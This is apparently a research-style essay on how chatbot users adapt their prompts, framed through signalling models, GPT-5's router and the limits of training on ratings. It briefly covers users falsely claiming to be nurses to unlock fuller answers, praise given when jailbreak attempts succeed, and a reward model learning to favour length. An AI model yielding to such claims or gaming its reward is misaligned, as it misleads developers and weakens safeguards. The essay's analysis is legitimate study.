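Participants in the DALL-E experiment had to write ten prompts and could triple their pay. Without such requirements or incentives, few people persist. The average Midjourney thread contained 1.58 prompts, and only 0.6 percent of threads reached ten. Experiments that require ten attempts therefore show how well people can adapt, but probably overstate how much they usually do.

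The participants could also see their mistakes, because the target was right next to their own image. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary doesn't see the better one that a different prompt would have produced. She will notice if the summary is too long and can ask for a shorter one next time, but if it omits an important point from an article she hasn't read, she has no reason to change her prompt.

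Part of the disagreement is about timing. The DALL-E experiment measured changes within 25 minutes, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson compared averages over whole quarters of a person's use. For their heaviest users, who were active on at least 26 days, the first quarter covers at least six days. If people settle on their wording within five sessions, much of their adaptation would happen during that first quarter, and comparing its average with the last quarter's would miss it.

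The log studies also use measures that many adapted prompts would not affect. When the user who wants a 300-word summary learns to ask for 200, her sentence gets no longer and its task and subject stay the same, so Hicke and Tomlinson would find no difference. Zhu and colleagues would probably not count the change as new wording either, because they treat a word limit as part of the request. Wen and colleagues did compare the text of queries and found that most final versions contained more information, but they looked only at queries that people had chosen to reword.

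Averages can also hide adaptation because one user may learn to write more while another learns to write less, leaving the mean unchanged. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that their users may have changed in different directions.

The arrival of new users explains why the population changed faster than its members, but not why people adapted to DALL-E and apparently not to Copilot. Shared tips might explain that difference. A person who joined Copilot in September 2024 could have learned how to prompt from friends, social media or another chatbot. She would then start with prompts that somebody else had already adapted, so her own log would show no learning.

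Some evidence suggests that advice affects how people prompt. The magic words on Midjourney spread through online communities that recommended them. Šekrst and Karlić also looked at a small sample of prompts associated with r/ChatGPT, a forum where people trade prompting advice. These prompts became more explicit and more polite, while those in their main sample became less so. But people who join such a forum may differ from other users in other ways, and nobody in these studies traced a tip from the people who posted it to those who used it.

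The results are also closer than they first appear. DALL-E 3 improved the average result by only 0.19 standard deviations, and adaptation accounted for half of that, or about 0.09. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in logs, where users are all working on different tasks.

### Chat models of 2025 and 2026

The two studies that followed individuals through their logs end in May and September 2024. Evidence about newer chatbots is more limited and comes mostly from comparing different people.

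In its March report on how people use its chatbot Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. In conversations from February 2026, the earlier group was about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as rated by Claude. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 after also controlling for country, type of use and choice of model.

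Anthropic considers learning a likely reason for this. But early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, which is especially plausible because heavy users in the Copilot study stood out from the start. People who got poor results may also have given up within six months.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 participants to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some participants used a model that had access to their earlier conversations or their survey answers. Several aspects of how people interacted with the model changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated exposure rather than personalization. People can evidently change their behaviour within a week, though not every such change improves their prompts.

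People can adapt quickly when they know what they want and can see how far off they are. The typical publicly shared ChatGPT prompt also changed between 2023 and 2025. It is still unknown how many of the prompts that today's chatbots receive are adapted, or whether people adapt again each time a company releases a new model. The old logs suggest that many users keep their opening phrases for months, but they provide little evidence about the details that matter most to a developer, such as a misstated length or a false claim to be a nurse.

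An experiment like the one with DALL-E could answer much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of two current chat models, give everyone the same tasks, and run each group's prompts on the other model. To learn about habits as well as ability, they would have to let people stop whenever they liked and bring them back over several weeks. None of the studies above has done this with chatbots. For now, the safest guess is that adaptation is common where users can spot an error at once and fix it with a few words, as with length and format, and much rarer where they can't tell that a better answer was available.

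## What a prompt says about the user once users adapt it

A developer who knows that users adapt their prompts can often still work out what those users want, if the developer also knows which model they had in mind. Suppose half the people who ask a chatbot for a summary want 200 words and the other half want 300. If the chatbot keeps to the length people state, only those who want 200 words will ask for 200.

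Now suppose the chatbot writes 1.5 times the requested length, and 80 percent of each group have learned this. Those who want 300 words ask for 200, and those who want 200 ask for 133. The other 20 percent are new and still ask for the length they want. Out of 100 users, 40 ask for 200 words because they want 300, and 10 because they want 200. A request for 200 words now has an 80 percent chance of coming from someone who wants 300.

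By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt comes from someone with a particular intent depends on how common each intent is, Pr(t), and on how people with each intent word their requests, Pr(x|t). The mix of intents is the same for both chatbots, and only the wording has changed. If a developer pools equal traffic from the two chatbots without tracking which prompts went to which, its best estimate is that 40 percent of requests for 200 words come from people who want 300, which is wrong for both chatbots. Recording which model answered doesn't quite solve this, because many people will still word their prompts for the old model in the days after an update.

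In *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026) apply Bayes' rule in the same way to searches on websites that may not want to give people what they ask for. In one example, a shopper finds that a site favours expensive headphones, so she adds a price cap. When the researchers tried a cap of $19 on a real shopping site, the second result cost $21. A site that expects shoppers to understate their budgets might treat a $19 cap as somewhat higher, and shoppers who expect this might set an even lower cap. The process settles if it reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. How much the site can then learn from a query depends largely on whether the two sides want the same thing.

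### Shared interests and conventions

Almost any wording can work if the user and the chatbot both take it to mean the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that signals can get their meaning solely from a stable pattern of use. His best-known example is the lanterns that warned Paul Revere how the British were coming, one if by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, as long as Revere and the man with the lanterns both used it.

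Summary length works the same way. If a chatbot writes summaries 1.5 times as long as requested, users can get the length they want by dividing it by 1.5 before they ask. With a chatbot that takes requests literally, they can just ask for the length they want. Both conventions are stable. Under the first, a user who starts asking for the length she really wants gets a summary that is too long, and if the developer makes the chatbot literal, everyone who has adapted gets summaries that are too short. Newcomers already know the literal convention, which is an advantage, but switching to it still causes errors until users notice the change.

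A convention can also leave some wishes unexpressed. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask for a summary, 70 want it for themselves and 30 want it for a child, but the chatbot writes the same summary whether or not the request mentions a child. Mentioning the child takes a little effort and changes nothing, so people stop doing it. The developer then sees 100 identical requests, and the best single answer to them is probably a summary for adults, which the chatbot already gives.

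This is a pooling equilibrium, in which people with different intents send the same message. Neither users nor the developer can improve the outcome alone. A user who mentions the child still gets the adult summary, and a developer who teaches the chatbot to write for children helps nobody if users don't ask for it. Everyone would be at least as well off if both changed. New users make this change possible, since some of them will mention the child before they learn that it makes no difference. For this purpose, their plain prompts are more useful to the developer than those of experienced users.

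Product features can encourage pooling too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a test feature in Codex, its programming tool, that suggests the user's next message, which she can accept by pressing Tab. She may accept a suggestion that is close enough to what she had in mind rather than type something more exact. People who wanted slightly different things would then send the same model-written message.

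### Cheap talk

Users and developers don't always want the same thing. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee would like the chatbot to spend more computation on her question than the company wants to pay for. If she can get the extra computation by saying her question is hard, she has a reason to exaggerate its difficulty.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One person knows something and sends a message about it, and another acts on the message. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it.

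Suppose the difficulty of a question is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company wants to use an amount of computation equal to the difficulty, and the user wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount used and the amount it wants. If the company took users' statements of difficulty literally, a user with a question of difficulty 0.5 would say 0.6. The company would learn to subtract 0.1, users would respond by adding 0.2, and so on, so no scale that reveals the exact difficulty can last.

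A cruder language can work. Users could say "easy" when the difficulty is below 0.3 and "hard" when it is above. The company would then spend the average for each range, 0.15 for "easy" and 0.65 for "hard". A user whose question has difficulty 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. Anyone with an easier question prefers "easy", and anyone with a harder one prefers "hard". A user at 0.2 would still like a bit more than she gets, but she can only ask for more by saying "hard", which would get her 0.65, far more than she wants.

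The closer the user's interests are to the company's, the more categories their shared language can have. If the amount the user wants exceeds the amount the company wants by b, a language with N categories can be stable only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. That allows at most two categories when b is 0.1 and seven when b is 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, only one category is possible, so the message conveys nothing. A language that conveys nothing is always possible, however close the interests, because users have no reason to choose their words carefully if the company ignores them.

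The model probably understates how much people reveal, since many will describe a question honestly even when exaggerating would benefit them. It also leaves out the possibility that a dissatisfied user goes elsewhere, which Aryal and colleagues include in a small example. A shop earns a commission c if it lists the more expensive of two pairs of headphones first, and loses L if it disappoints the shopper. If c is smaller than L, the shop follows her request for cheap headphones. If c is larger, it lists the expensive pair first however she words her query.

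Their analysis assumes that each side knows what the other gains and loses, which is knowledge a shopper may not have. They also prove that finding the query that gets the most information out of a biased source is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Real users are unlikely to find the best query by trial and error unless the choice is simple.

### Costly signals

A message can be more precise if sending it takes effort or money. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as able workers find it easier to get. More generally, either the difficulty of getting the degree or the benefit of having it has to differ between the people the employer wants to tell apart.

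Asking a chatbot to think hard can have a cost of this kind, because the user has to wait. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, models a company that offers a fast model and a slower, more accurate one. Subscribers pay nothing extra for each question, so waiting is the only cost of asking one more. Mahmood's users decide only whether to keep trying or give up, but the same costs and benefits can be applied to wording. A user should ask for the slow model if

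value of a correct answer × increase in the chance of getting one > cost of the extra wait

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points. On an easy question, the slow model raises the chance of success from 95 to 97 percent, a gain of 0.2 points. On a hard one, it raises the chance from 40 to 80 percent, a gain of 4. If the extra wait takes away 1 point, only people with hard questions will ask for the slow model, so a request for it is a believable sign that the question is hard. If the model becomes faster and the wait takes away only 0.1 points, everyone will ask for it. If the wait takes away 5, nobody will.

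A company can't assume that its waiting times fall in the useful range, and it may not be trying to put them there. Mahmood finds that a company with little risk of losing subscribers can save money by slowing its models down, because this discourages repeated use. Mahmood also cites *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) for the more hopeful result that explicit costly signals can make it easier for users to teach an algorithm what they want.

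Exaggeration may carry a penalty, such as discomfort at saying something untrue. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who each have a private reference point, such as an analyst's own valuation of a company, and who incur a penalty for reporting something different. A chatbot user's closest equivalent to this reference point is her plain prompt. With no penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk and its coarse categories. But with any penalty, however small, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver learns something, and as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the receiver comes close to learning the whole truth.

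This happens because people exaggerate more when exaggerating is less of a burden. Their reports then spread over such a wide range that differences in their private reference points hardly matter, and a receiver who knows the pattern can work backwards from the reports to the truth. The senders bear the burden of this precision, and their total burden doesn't shrink to zero.

Two of the conditions are doubtful for chatbots. The developer would have to know how much people exaggerate, and the scale they use would need to have no upper limit. Bertomeu notes that in earlier work by the economist Navin Kartik, a scale with an upper limit can lead senders at the high end to give the same report. The old commands in Claude Code had such a limit, "ultrathink", so anyone who wanted at least that much thinking would have typed the same word.

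### Higher stakes and muddled information

Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explain in *Muddled Information* (2019) why a signal can become less informative when more depends on it. In their model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody rewarded them for it, and in how easily they can game the signal. The receiver can't see either. When little is at stake, most people do what comes naturally, so the receiver learns something about them. When more is at stake, those who are good at gaming change their behaviour the most, so the signal reflects skill at gaming more and the natural action less. The receiver could correct for this if everyone exaggerated by the same known amount.

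Suppose 30 percent of questions are hard, and everyone who asks a hard question adds the phrase "think hard" to the prompt. If nobody else adds it, every question with the phrase is hard. If half the people with easy questions also add it, then out of every 100 questions, 30 hard ones and 35 easy ones contain it, so the chance that a question with the phrase is hard falls to 30/65, or 46 percent. If everyone adds it, the chance is 30 percent, the same as for all questions, and the phrase no longer helps the company distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

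The phrase loses its value gradually, and its absence stays informative for longer than its presence. When half the people with easy questions use it, every question without it is still easy, so the company can send those 35 questions to the fast model without making a mistake.

The phrase is evidence of a hard question only to the extent that people use it more often for hard questions than for easy ones. If half of all users have read about it and add it to everything, while the other half have never heard of it, a question with the phrase is again hard only 30 percent of the time. The phrase then identifies people who read prompting tips. Giving much better answers to prompts that contain it would encourage more people to learn the trick. A company could limit this by committing to react less to the phrase, but it would then sometimes ignore people who mean it.

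Other evidence in a question can make up for an unreliable phrase. Before the company reads a question, the odds that it is hard are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If half the people with easy questions use the phrase, seeing it doubles the odds to 0.86. Suppose the question also contains a long mathematical formula, which is four times as common in hard questions as in easy ones, whether or not people write the phrase. The odds rise to 3.4, a probability of 77 percent. A formula is also harder to fake, because adding one to a simple question changes the question.

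### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it included a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had explicitly asked for more thought, for instance by writing "think hard about this". OpenAI thereby told readers of the announcement how to ask for the slower model.

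OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* also reports that the router was continuously trained on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. The first two depend on users and their habits. Correctness is a useful check on the phrase. If the slow model did no better than the fast one on many of the questions containing the phrase, the router could in principle learn to give it less weight.

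Users had some reason to add "think hard" even when they weren't trying to exploit it. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, complained that GPT-5 was "somewhat arbitrary" in deciding which problems were hard. It treated one of his examples as easy about two-thirds of the time, he adds in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive*. A user who fears that the router will misjudge her question might add the phrase as a precaution, even when she isn't sure how hard the question is. The Bayesian calculation above assumes that users know how hard their questions are.

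Users also couldn't easily learn when the phrase was necessary. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that because OpenAI's models are a black box, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had already used a router. A user who can't see the router has to infer its rules from the answers, and those rules may change as the router learns.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. They now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they chose "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said in its release notes that the change was meant "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, gives a different reason, that slow answers were reducing the number of daily ChatGPT users. With automatic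 switching, the share of free users who used reasoning had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent.

That increase doesn't show that people overused "think hard". The 7 percent covers all use of reasoning, including cases where the router selected it without the user asking for it. Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder gives a figure for how often people wrote the phrase, let alone how often they wrote it with easy questions. Neither account suggests that OpenAI withdrew the router because the phrase had lost its meaning.

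It is equally uncertain whether waiting kept the phrase a reliable sign of a hard question. People clearly disliked waiting, if slow answers drove them away. OpenAI also shortened the default thinking time for GPT-5.2 in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Both facts suggest that many people with easy questions had a reason not to ask for more thought. But waiting bothers some people much more than others. Someone who makes coffee after sending a question can ask for the slow model every time, but someone with a meeting in two minutes can't, even if the question is hard. The phrase would then identify patient people as well as hard questions, which is the kind of muddling that Frankel and Kartik describe.

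OpenAI has since moved towards separate controls. Paying users could keep automatic switching as a setting. In August 2026, free users got a "Think" button, and Plus and Pro users got a slider for how much thought to put into each response (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). A button is clearer than a phrase because users don't have to guess which words the model will respond to. But it doesn't change the incentives, since a person with an easy question can press it just as easily.

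Waiting may now do less to discourage users from requesting extra thinking they don't need. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT that can begin answering while it continues to think, so users can start reading before the full answer is ready. If extra thinking no longer delays the part of the answer they want, users with easy questions have little reason to decline it. A limit on the number of slow answers could discourage them instead, because using one on an easy question would leave fewer for hard ones.

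### Claims about who is asking

Claiming to be a nurse inconveniences the user even less than asking the chatbot to think hard, because it doesn't make them wait. Users may also make this claim falsely without meaning any harm. For example, someone who wants a plain answer about a dose may have found that the chatbot gives one to nurses and a warning to everyone else.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company's model Claude should behave. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution recommends imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Since Claude will have to treat everyone who sends the same prompt alike, it should in effect choose a response policy for the whole group.

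For many requests, the mix of people asking hardly matters. Under its constitution, Claude should help with some tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because they could do little harm. It should refuse others even if only a tiny fraction have bad intentions, because those few could do great harm. A user's claim about who they are matters mainly for requests between these extremes, where the right response depends on how many of the people making that claim are telling the truth.

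The share of self-described nurses who really are nurses depends on how the chatbot responds to the claim. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a medicine, 100 of them are nurses, and all the nurses mention their job. If the claim doesn't change the answer, perhaps 5 of the other 900 also make it, and 95 percent of those who say they are nurses are. If the claim gets a fuller answer and people find out, perhaps 180 of the other 900 will make it. Then 280 people say they are nurses, and only 36 percent of them are.

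Suppose also that the fuller answer is best overall if at least half the people who claim to be nurses are telling the truth. A developer who looks at messages sent under the stricter policy will conclude that it should trust the claim. Once it does and word gets around, the developer will conclude from the same calculation that it should stop. It could alternate between the two policies indefinitely, with each decision right for the people who had been writing but wrong for those who write next. To apply the constitution's exercise well, Claude would have to imagine the people who would send the message once they knew how it responds. A request reworded after a refusal raises the same difficulty, because it reflects what the user has learned about the policy as well as what she wants.

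A developer can also use evidence that is harder to fake. In January 2026, OpenAI began using people's stated age, the age of their account, the times of day they were active and their patterns of use to predict whether ChatGPT users were under 18. Adults whom the system wrongly classifies as under 18 can verify their age with a selfie. When OpenAI offered university students $100 in credits, it required them to verify their status through their university email.

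Patterns of use are harder to fake than a birth date, but people can still change them if they learn which ones matter. Verification is more reliable, but it requires honest users to do extra work and give up some privacy. A nurse with one question about a dose might prefer an answer with a warning to going through verification.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

When people with different intents send the same prompt, collecting more such prompts doesn't help a model tell those intents apart. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) turns this into a lower bound on a model's error, and illustrates it with patients who rate their pain from 1 to 10. If the real severity is a number between 0 and 1, patients at 0.61 and 0.69 both report a 7. A model's best guess for everyone who reports a 7 is 0.65, which will typically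 be off by about 0.03, however many patients the model learns from.

The first theorem concerns a set of K tasks that are equally likely and together make up a share α of everything people ask. It assumes that the tasks are different enough that no single response can serve two of them well. Specifically, if the system has the same information for any two tasks, its loss averaged over both is at least δ. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of answers the user would want and the distribution the model produces. Finally, B is an upper limit on how much information about the task gets through to the part of the system that produces the answer. The average loss is then at least

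α × δ × (1 − (B + log 2) / log K)

whenever this is positive. For example, identifying one of 1,024 equally likely tasks takes 10 bits of information. If only 4 bits get through, the bracket equals 1 − (4 + 1)/10, so the loss is at least half of αδ. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which shows that with so little information any method of guessing the task must be wrong at least half the time. Neither the size of the model nor the amount of training data appears in the formula.

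However, the limit B is an assumption, and a few well-chosen words could easily carry 10 bits, enough to pick one task out of 1,024. Mguni and colleagues reply that B should count only the information about the task that remains after people word the prompt and the system processes it, which may be much less than the prompt's length suggests. That is reasonable, but they don't measure B for any real chatbot, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how large the error is in practice.

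The bound can also be far too low. With only two tasks, such as summaries for adults and for children, the formula gives a minimum loss of zero even if everyone sends the same prompt. Yet the model must then treat both groups alike, so its average loss is at least δ by the theorem's assumption.

A second theorem covers errors that remain when it is clear what the user wants but the system's rules prevent that response. Suppose a doctor wants the model to estimate the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and the right answer is 90 percent, but a cautious policy caps such estimates at 60 percent. The loss from answering 60 percent is about 0.23. If this happens in a fifth of cases, the average loss is at least about 0.045 however much data the system has, because the cap still applies.

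This second bound depends on how people write their prompts, because Mguni and colleagues let the restrictions vary with the prompt and calculate the minimum loss for a given way of prompting. If the cap applies only when the doctor leaves out the test results, she can avoid the loss by including them. The developer can't avoid the error as long as people prompt as they do, but a user who adapts may be able to.

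Their last theorem combines the two results. For some families of tasks, the average loss stays above the larger of the two bounds even if researchers have unlimited data to measure it. The theorem doesn't imply that models fail at every task, and linking measured losses to true ones requires further statistical assumptions.

Mguni and colleagues compare their setting to cheap talk, but they don't assume that users choose their best response or that the two sides reach an equilibrium. In their theorems, the amount of information in a prompt is therefore a fixed limit, but when users adapt, it depends on how the model responds. In the "think hard" example, the phrase carries 0.88 bits about whether a question is hard if only people with hard questions use it, 0.23 bits if half the people with easy questions use it too, and none if everyone does.

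More data can't restore that information, but changing how the chatbot responds might. Mguni and colleagues suggest letting people supply images or answer follow-up questions. Sometimes it may be enough for the chatbot to start acting on a distinction people had stopped making, as long as they find out that it does. For example, if it starts writing simpler summaries whenever someone mentions a child, parents have a reason to mention the child again.

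## What feedback measures when prompts are adapted

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked the answer to the prompt she sent, but not whether the chatbot would have answered her plain prompt well or how much trouble she took to find a wording that worked. People who have given up on the chatbot don't leave ratings. A developer that trains for good ratings is therefore optimizing a score that can differ a lot from how much people benefit.

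### The measured and the intended objective

The measured objective is the average rating over the induced distribution, which is the mix of prompts and feedback that arises because this particular model is in use. Let D(x) be the share of logged prompts that read x, and f(x,y) the average rating that people who sent x gave to answer y. If every answer gets a rating,

measured objective = Σ D(x) p(y|x) f(x,y), summed over all prompts x and answers y

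The intended objective is the value people get from the chatbot minus the effort of getting it, averaged over everyone with a need it could meet:

intended objective = Σ Pr(t) Pr(x|t) [Σ p(y|x) u(t,y) − c(x)]

The inner sum runs over answers, and the outer sum runs over intents and prompts. As before, u(t,y) is the value of answer y to a user with intent t, and c(x) is the effort of writing prompt x. Sending nothing counts as a prompt with zero value and zero effort, so the average includes people who don't ask.

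The gap is the measured objective minus the intended one. Both are on the same scale if approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, and a good answer is worth 1 to the user and a useless one 0. The gap matters when it is larger for some models than for others. If it were the same for every model, the developer would still pick the best one.

There can be a gap even if everyone rates honestly. Suppose a share s of the people with a need ask the chatbot, a share A of those people are satisfied, and asking costs them C on average. The intended objective is then s(A − C). If M is the approval rate in the log,

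gap = M − s(A − C) = (M − A) + sC + (1 − s)A

The term M − A is positive when satisfied people send more than their share of the logged requests. The term sC is effort, which the ratings don't measure. The rest comes from people who send no request because they have either given up on this kind of task or stopped using the chatbot.

For example, take 100 people who need summaries equally often, and a chatbot that writes 1.5 times the requested length.

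| Group | People | Value of the answer | Effort | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have adapted and divide by 1.5 | 64 | 1 | 0.1 | Approve |
| Ask plainly | 16 | 0 | 0 | Disapprove |
| Use the chatbot, but not for summaries | 12 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Have left | 8 | 0 | 0 | None |

If each of the 80 people who ask rates one summary, the approval rate is 80 percent, but the intended objective is only 64 × 0.9 / 100, or 0.576.

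### Four sources of the gap

The 80 percent figure correctly measures what share of the people who asked were satisfied. But a developer could easily conclude from it that the chatbot gets the length right four times in five, when it answers every plain request at the wrong length. The figure can also rise without any improvement in the chatbot. If each of the 64 adapted users rates ten summaries a month and each of the 16 newcomers rates one, approval is 640 out of 656, or 98 percent, which adds 0.18 to the gap.

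Fixing the problem would at first look like a mistake. Suppose the developer gives the same 80 people a version that keeps to the stated length. The 64 who divide the length they want by 1.5 now get summaries a third too short. If each person rates one summary, approval drops to 20 percent until those users notice the change.

**Effort.** A user can click the same thumbs-up after typing one line or after spending twenty minutes on a prompt. So two models may get equal ratings even if one needs a page of instructions to do what the other does from a sentence. In the example, effort adds 0.064 to the gap.

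**Abandoned prompts.** One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues said they probably wouldn't even try a task again if it had taken seven prompts. The developer then sees fewer such requests and may conclude that people don't care about the task. The 12 people who have stopped asking for summaries add 0.096.

The 8 people who left add another 0.064. A developer can count departures but can't tell from them what those people would have asked next. Departures can also make a worse chatbot look better. Suppose one chatbot keeps all 100 users and satisfies 85 of them, while another drives away 40 and satisfies 57 of the remaining 60. The second has a higher approval rate, 95 percent against 85, but satisfies 28 fewer people.

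Some developers check whether ratings predict which users keep using a chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied heart reactions to Meta's chatbot. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This correlation is modest and doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay. Han and colleagues also warn that it is much harder to build a reward model for long-term outcomes such as retention.

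### What studies of real feedback found

Users don't complain about most chatbot failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to check 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and these found some kind of failure in 63 percent. In 79 percent of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12 percent, the user's reaction revealed the failure, and the rest were mixed. In one common type of failure, the answer served a different goal from the user's but was plausible enough that the user didn't remark on it.

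Many of these users had little chance to complain, because 63 percent of the conversations contained only one user message. But even in longer conversations, half the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single prompts. The newer models failed much less often. Most of their failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

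The people who do complain are unlikely to be typical. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a model rate how skilfully users handled the chatbot in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. They found failures in 64 percent of the conversations with the most fluent users, and 59 percent of those failures were visible. For the least fluent users, the figures were 24 and 12 percent. This means there were about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for the most fluent users and 3 for the least fluent. A developer who counted complaints would think the most fluent users' failure rate was thirteen times as high, when it was less than three times as high.

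Some of the difference in failure rates arises because fluent users attempt harder tasks. The method also produces part of the difference in visibility, because the model rated fluency from the same conversations and rated users higher if they refined or questioned the answers. Still, if the people who silently accept bad answers are also the ones who adapt their prompts badly, the log will contain little evidence of their trouble.

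Sharma and colleagues asked 16 people why they don't give better feedback. They identified four barriers: the chatbot loses track of the goal, its claims are hard to verify, people struggle to explain what is wrong, and they give the chatbot too little information to correct the mistake. One participant said of failed attempts, "I accept a sub-optimal reply and fix it manually." Several of the five inexperienced participants didn't know they could give feedback. In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback when the interface let them comment on specific passages and helped them refine vague reactions. Such an interface would improve the record of what people think of an answer, but not of how they would have prompted a different model.

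Liu and colleagues scored prompts separately from answers, using a rubric covering qualities such as specificity and complexity. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better on average than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models, the prompts that led to praise were worse on average than random ones. Many of them came from people who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it did. Praise can therefore follow a good prompt, a good answer, or an answer the developer would rather not encourage.

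A rubric can't identify adapted prompts, though. It would give a request for 200 words the same score as a request for 300, even if only one was meant to correct for the chatbot's habits.

Liu and colleagues also tried to train models on complaints. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two smaller models on the results. Using the complaints gave higher scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short two-part questions, but lower scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more explicit requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may discourage it from following a prompt closely. The developer faces the same dilemma with the user who asks for 150 words and wants 300.

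*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) disputes that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. In the study, models revised answers with and without seeing users' complaints. On real complaints, a larger model fixed the problem 89 percent of the time when it saw the complaint and 70 percent when it didn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. These are rough estimates, because a human annotator and the model that judged the revisions agreed only weakly on whether real complaints had been met. In a cleaner test with errors the researchers had planted, seeing the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent.

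The researchers then had another model judge which revision was better, showing it the original request but not the complaint. In cases with real complaints where only the revision informed by the complaint had solved the problem, the judge chose that revision 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. It tended to favour changes of style over corrections of substance. Evaluations that rely on such judges can therefore make useful feedback look worthless.

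Don-Yehiya and colleagues also come closest to separating bad prompts from bad answers. Before the test, they had a model discard complaints that applied only to the person making them. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe could still suit other people who send the same prompt. The model kept 47.9 percent of the complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of its decisions. But its decisions were based only on the text, which doesn't show whether a user left something out because an earlier model used to infer it.

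Kleine Buening and colleagues' method of training directly on follow-up messages has no such step. It changes how the model answers a given prompt without checking whether the prompt was the problem. Suppose a user still asks for 200 words out of habit, gets exactly 200 from a new model, and replies that she wanted more. Training would then push the model to write more than 200 words for everyone who asks for 200.

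The method also can't learn from conversations in which the user never replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations and had to drop some 6,000 for this reason. Follow-ups about something else had almost no effect on training, and occasionally a slightly positive one. A user who changes the subject instead of complaining about a failure may therefore be counted as mildly satisfied.

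None of these studies fully separates the quality of the prompt from the quality of the answer. To do that, researchers would need to know what the user wanted and how the same model would have answered a differently worded prompt. Jahani and colleagues could make such a comparison in the DALL-E experiment because they chose the target pictures and replayed prompts on both models.

### Goodhart's law

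The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own remark, from 1975, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, someone pushes the measure so far that the usual correlation no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. In *adversarial* Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it, someone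 tries to game the measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal form of Goodhart's law. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better.

The causal form of Goodhart's law fits adapted prompts best. A high approval rate may mean that the chatbot understands people or that they have learned to work around it, and a developer can raise approval without improving understanding. Approval will rise as users gain experience, even if the chatbot stays the same. Goodhart's original wording fits well too. While the chatbot writes 50% more than requested, people who ask for 200 words reliably approve of 300. If the developer changes how the chatbot treats stated lengths, people will eventually change what they ask for, and this regularity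 will disappear.

The adversarial form applies to users who give deliberately false ratings, but not to users who adapt their prompts, because they want a good answer now and aren't trying to influence the score. The regressional form affects any noisy rating, whether or not the user has adapted.

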